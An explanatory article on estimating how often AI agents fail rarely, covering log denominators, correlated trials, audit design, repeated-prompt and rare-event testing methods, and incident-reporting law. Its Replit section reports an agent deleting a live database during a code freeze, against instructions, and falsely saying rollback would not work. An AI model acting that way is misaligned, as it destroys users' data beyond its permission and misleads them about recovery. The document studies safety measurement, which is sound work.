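Suppose the log shows 100,000 tasks and one deletion, and the developer would have noticed any other deletion. If every task was a real trial, the result favors the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 over the rival rate of 1 in 1,000 by about 10^41 to 1. If only 1,000 of the tasks were real trials, the result favors the rival rate by 37 to 1.

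### What inflates a usage count

In the table, an auditor removes irrelevant entries from an invented log, one kind at a time, and keeps the single deletion throughout.

| Entries removed | Entries left | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.63 | about 10^−41 |
| The developer's automated tests | 60,000 | 0.45 | about 10^−24 |
| Duplicates and retries | 45,000 | 0.36 | 4 × 10^−18 |
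| Older versions of the model | 20,000 | 0.18 | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| Tasks in which the agent could not delete files | 4,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Tasks with no data that the agent was told to keep | 1,000 | 0.01 | 37 |

Some of these removals need judgment. Automated tests may run the same few hundred tasks every night on a disposable disk, which adds thousands of entries but hardly any new situations. A network error can make a program send one request twice, so the log has two lines for one action. If the agent repeated the work after an error, it had a second opportunity to delete something, although the second attempt probably went much like the first. A single task may produce a dozen entries when the agent hands parts of it to subordinate agents. Tasks done by an older version can count at a reduced weight.

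The last two rows matter most and are the hardest to fill in. Developers routinely record the time, customer and model version, but they seldom record whether the disk held anything the agent had been told to protect.

The auditor mainly has to find out whether more or less than 4.65% of this log's entries are relevant, and doesn't need the exact share. At 4.65%, the log contains about 4,650 trials, and one failure in that many trials favors neither rate.

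Logs can also leave out real trials. If customers run the agent on their own servers and the developer never sees those tasks, the usage count is too low and the agent looks worse than it is.

Even a clean log mixes tasks with very different risks. Suppose an agent destroys protected data in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that involve such data, and never in any other task. If 1% of all tasks involve protected data, the failure rate over the whole log is 1 in 100,000. Both rates are correct, so a developer could quote 1 in 100,000 and a critic 1 in 1,000 for the same agent.

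Differences in risk between tasks have little effect on the estimate of the average risk. When failures are rare and independent, the probability of any number of failures depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual risks. The log therefore gives a fair estimate for its own mix of tasks, but a customer who uses the agent only to clean up disks full of protected files faces a hundred times the average risk.

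### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was in force at the time. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin had instructed the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent also incorrectly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

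Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Estimating how often such a deletion happens requires a number of trials, and there are several ways to count them, each narrower than the last.

In September 2025, Replit reported more than 40 million users, many of whom may never have used the agent. The same announcement gives over 500,000 professional users, and Sacra's *Replit at $106M ARR*, which is investor research, estimates about 175,000 paying customers. None of these figures is a count of trials, because each person may have given the agent hundreds of tasks or none.

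Masad told Poyar (2025), in *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR*, that Replit's agent had made more than two million apps in six months. Replit has not published how many agent sessions this took. If each app took between 1 and 20 sessions, the total was between about 2 million and 40 million.

*Sessions with write access to live data.* Of those apps, 100,000 were hosted in production, where people were using them. Suppose between a tenth and all of these had a live database the agent could change, and their owners ran between 1 and 20 sessions on each. That gives 10,000 to 2 million sessions.

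*Sessions under an explicit freeze.* Nobody has published a figure for this either. If between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 of the sessions with write access took place under a freeze, there were between 10 and 100,000 such sessions.

Replit did not claim a specific failure rate, so the table uses the claimed and rival rates from the running example. It uses the Bayes factor for *at least* one failure, because the news of Lemkin's loss does not rule out other losses.

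| Denominator | Number | Rate that fits one failure best | Bayes factor, at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | over 40 million | below 1 in 40 million | 1.0 |
| Agent sessions | 2 million to 40 million | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 40 million | 1.0 |
| Sessions with write access to live data | 10,000 to 2 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | 10.5 to 1.0 |
| Sessions under an explicit freeze | 10 to 100,000 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 to 1.6 |

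The ranges below the first row rest on assumptions, and somebody who knows the product better could narrow them. Even so, they show that the published figures barely help determine how much the deletion should change belief. With any of the large denominators, the deletion is no evidence for one rate over the other. With the narrowest denominator, it could be anything from strong evidence against a low rate to hardly any. Giving equal weight to each tenfold step between 10 and 100,000 frozen sessions produces a Bayes factor of about 6.5.

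The right row depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the agent obeys a freeze, only sessions with a freeze count. If the claim is that the agent does not destroy live data, all sessions with write access count. A reader who only wants to know how safe coding agents are in general, and would have heard about the same failure at any company, should also count other companies' sessions.

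Replit's fixes also changed what counts as a trial. Fortune reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. If the separation works, an agent in a development session can no longer reach live data. Millions of later sessions without a deletion would then be good evidence that the barrier holds, but no evidence that the agent has become better at obeying a freeze.

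### Trials that succeed or fail together

Even after an auditor removes every irrelevant entry, a log may contain fewer independent trials than entries, because some entries were bound to turn out alike. For example, one customer may run a hundred tasks with the same settings on the same folder. If the settings are safe, all hundred will probably go well, and the last ninety will add little evidence to the first ten.

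The *effective number of trials* allows for this. Suppose the n trials fall into groups of m, and that c is the correlation between the results of any two trials in the same group. Then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)c).

All n trials count when c = 0, because they are independent, but only n/m count when c = 1, because each group then amounts to one trial. The formula comes from the variance of the observed failure rate, which grouping multiplies by 1 + (m − 1)c. The table applies the formula to 100,000 relevant trials in groups of 100.

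| Correlation within a group (c) | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,300 |
| 0.1 | 9,170 |
| 0.5 | 1,980 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01, which nobody would notice by looking at the log, halves the effective number.

The effective number of trials measures how precise an estimate is and only roughly indicates the Bayes factor. With 1,980 trials in the usual formula, one failure counts against the claim by 14 to 1. For the same correlation, the beta-binomial model, which draws each group's failure rate from a beta distribution, gives a Bayes factor of 0.59, because more groups would contain at least one failure than the effective number implies. Both results are weak evidence compared with the odds of 10^41 to 1 if all the trials had been independent.

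Recent models' errors show how strong such correlations can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and averaged 85.8% when success required being right on all 16 tries for a family, four per variant.

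The fall is smaller than it would have been if errors were independent. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. With independent errors, it would have been right on all 16 tries in about 70% of families, but it was right on all 16 in 92.4%. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Given four tries at the same question, it was right at least once 97.9% of the time, barely more often than on one try, so if it got a question wrong once, it nearly always got it wrong again. Its 3,264 answers therefore carry little more information about its overall error rate than 544 would.

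Changing the wording or the picture gave much more independent evidence than repeating the question. Among the best 12 models, the correlation between variants in a family was 0.09 to 0.20, so four variants were worth about 2.5 to 3.1 independent questions. Weaker models were less consistent on repeats. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in accuracy came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions on which its answers varied.

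Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the test contains far more difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions, and these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. How errors cluster is more relevant to the agent. If its deletions depend mainly on the situation, 1,000 varied tasks give much more information about its failure rate than one task repeated 1,000 times.

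Different models may also share a weakness. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and did well on the other three. So a rival agent's clean record on similar tasks is only partly independent evidence.

### Small doubts about independence

An auditor rarely knows c and may be only fairly sure that the trials were independent, which may not be enough for a cautious assessor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use conservative Bayesian inference, a worst-case method, to account for this doubt.

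Their model has two unknowns. One is the failure probability of a single test, x. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures come in runs. In the extreme case of λ = 1, the first result repeats for ever, so the probability of n successes in a row is

1 − x,

however large n is. Software with a failure rate of 1 in 10 would then have a 90% chance of passing a million tests.

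Suppose an assessor wants to show that a reactor's protection system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and leaves a 5% chance that the system's results come in runs. As tests succeed, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises almost as fast as it would if the results were certain to be independent, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because a clean record becomes less likely as it gets longer if the software fails independently at any rate above zero, but is equally likely at any length if the software's results never change.

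A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on the failure rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to results coming in runs, the limit rises to 1 in 10, about 2,100 times as high.

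At the failure rate the assessor had hoped for, 1 in 100,000, the probability of 100,000 clean tests is only 37%. If the failure rate is 1 in 10 but every test gives the same result, the probability is 90%. The clean record therefore raises the 0.35% doubt to about 1%, the most that 99% confidence allows.

Few people would expect an AI agent to repeat its first result forever, but the model also covers more ordinary problems. The test tasks may all have been easy, or the program that checks for deletions may be broken and report success every time. Salako and Zhao mention both possibilities, and either could produce 100,000 clean results from a bad agent.

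A first failure can therefore make a long log more believable. If the log contains one isolated deletion among many thousands of successes, the results do change and the checking program can detect a deletion, so both explanations that worried the cautious assessor become much less plausible. With enough further successes, worst-case confidence can then rise towards certainty, which it could not do after a perfect record.

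Each failure still greatly increases the number of successes the assessor needs, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. If the assessor initially believed at least as strongly that results come in runs as that the software meets its target, a few isolated failures permanently reduce worst-case confidence to zero. The model relates each result only to the one before it and cannot represent a software update or a risk that varies with the time of year.

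An independent check of the log is therefore more informative than its last 50,000 entries. An auditor can plant a few deletions and see whether the checking program finds them. If it does, the auditor can dismiss the possibility that the program is broken without running any more tasks.

### Auditing the log and the rate

An auditor can estimate the number of relevant trials with a few days of reading. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 entries at random from the log of 100,000 and finds that 10 were real opportunities to destroy protected data. The 95% confidence interval for the relevant share is 0.48% to 1.83%, which corresponds to about 480 to 1,830 real trials in the log. Over that range, the Bayes factor against the claim from the one failure falls from 62 to 16, which is still fairly strong evidence. Counting all 100,000 entries as trials would instead give odds of 10^41 to 1 for the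 claim.

Refuting the claim directly is not very expensive either. The auditor could run 5,000 relevant tasks and reject the developer's figure if at least two end in a deletion. This test would have a 96% chance of catching an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, and about a 1 in 800 chance of rejecting an agent that exactly meets the claim.

A random audit supports a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 if the upper 95% confidence limit is no higher than that rate. This takes about 300,000 relevant tasks with no failures, or 474,000 with one. Even agents that are safer than claimed will often miss this standard.

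| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300,000 tasks, no failure allowed | Chance of passing: 474,000 tasks, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 92% |

An agent twice as safe as the developer claims would fail either audit more often than not. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs an agent about ten times safer than claimed, or a much longer audit.

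The auditor also has to choose between the two designs in advance. Suppose the plan is to stop at 300,000 tasks if there is no failure and to go on to 474,000 if there is one. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass only 5% of the time under either rule alone, but 7.6% of the time under the combined plan, because it can still pass after failing once in the first 300,000 tasks.

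The sample must be drawn at random from the relevant tasks, so the auditor needs a list of them. Taking at most one task from each customer avoids most of the correlation within groups. With 100 tasks from each customer and a correlation of 0.01, the required sample grows from 300,000 tasks to about 597,000. The auditor should compare the protected files before and after each task rather than wait for complaints. A check that misses one deletion in ten raises the required sample from 300,000 tasks to about 333,000.

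### Repeating the same prompt

Developers can also test an agent before release, when no log exists. Many safety tests give a model each prompt only once or a few times, which can miss occasional failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four older or smaller models about 90 prompts from a standard safety benchmark, with 3 tries per prompt in one round and up to 100 in another.

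For every model, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower after the longer round. This is expected, because a model that fails on a prompt 2% of the time has a 6% chance of at least one failure in three tries and an 87% chance in 100 tries.

The results also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When only harmful answers counted, Google's small model Gemma 3N failed 4.25 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Adding failures to refuse raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent answers as well lowered it to 2.5. A log that records "one failure" without defining the term has the same problem, because its failure count depends on the definition.

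Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but warns that this is an approximation and may make its ranges too narrow. The 9,000 answers from each model in the longer round came from 90 prompts, so they provide much more evidence about those prompts than about the thousands of others that users might write. Repetition is also a poor way to measure very low failure rates, since 100 tries of one prompt without a failure rule out only rates above about 3% on that prompt. The method works best for finding situations where a model fails fairly often, and a developer can then check how common those situations are in real use.

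### Estimating a rare failure by making it common

Some newer methods are meant to estimate very low failure rates without running hundreds of thousands of tasks. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from the fact that developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning a model, which means giving it extra training. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows the direction in which it changed, and changing it in the opposite direction makes the failure common enough to count.

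A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. Let M be the earlier model and N the fine-tuned one. For each possible next token, ALE calculates the difference

d = log p(M) − log p(N),

and builds an artificial model whose log-probability for that token is

log p(M) + αd − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

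Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values increasingly undo what the training did. The method has three steps.

1. *Amplify.* ALE generates text at several values of α.
2. *Locate.* It measures how far the artificial model has moved from the earlier one at each value. This needs no judgment about which outputs are failures. The measurements suggest a value, α*, at which failures should be frequent but not yet close to universal.
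3. *Estimate.* It generates 1,024 outputs at α*, checks each for the failure, and calculates the failure rate, P*. It also calculates from the token probabilities how quickly each failing output becomes more likely as α rises. The average of these speeds, s, is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.

If that slope stays the same all the way down, the failure rate at any lower value β is

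P* × e^(s(β − α*)).

In the main example, the model had to write a line of code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. A plain comparison counted as a failure. At α* = 4.5, the artificial model failed 124 times in 1,024, or 12%. ALE has to extrapolate a distance of 5.5 from there to reach the fine-tuned model. If the slope were 1.7, the estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 95,000. If the slope were 10% lower, the estimate would be 1 in 37,000, about 2.5 times as high.

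Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. Directly counting the rarest failures can take hundreds of thousands of outputs, while ALE used about 1,000 checked outputs and roughly 2,000 unchecked ones for each measurement.

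A factor of three is good enough to tell the claimed rate from the rival rate in the running example, which differ by a factor of 100, but not to certify that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 rather than below 1 in 50,000. The tests covered only one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on short pieces of code. ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model, so a customer or journalist cannot use it on a closed product. It estimates how often chosen prompts lead to a specified failure, so somebody still has to find out how often customers create such situations.

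*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers in parallel, drops some that look harmless partway through, and copies those that seem to be heading for a failure. Weights correct for the copying, so the estimate is right on average, and the method needs no extra training. In the main example, where the true rate was about 1 in 80,000, the best versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and estimates from single runs typically varied by more than the rate itself.

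In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found on very small models that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse. One method was less biased, while another tended to overestimate. An auditor who fears missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, but a developer deciding between two versions of an agent would do better with the less biased one.

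### Usage counts in reporting rules

Regulators could make much of this checking unnecessary by asking for usage counts, but the main AI incident rules now in force do not require them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code of practice for these companies, reports should include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response, and related patterns found in later monitoring, such as data on near misses. The code does not call for a count of how often people used the model. Article 73, on high-risk AI systems, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but does not require a usage count either.

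California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires even less. A developer must report the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law is aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a deleted folder would not normally qualify.

Article 86 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices, including software, to report regularly on sales volume, the estimated size of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. A similar rule for AI agents would give the public a usage count. To provide the number of trials, the rule would also have to require an estimate of how many of those uses were ones in which the agent could have caused the harm. A random sample of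 a thousand log entries would usually be enough to make that estimate.
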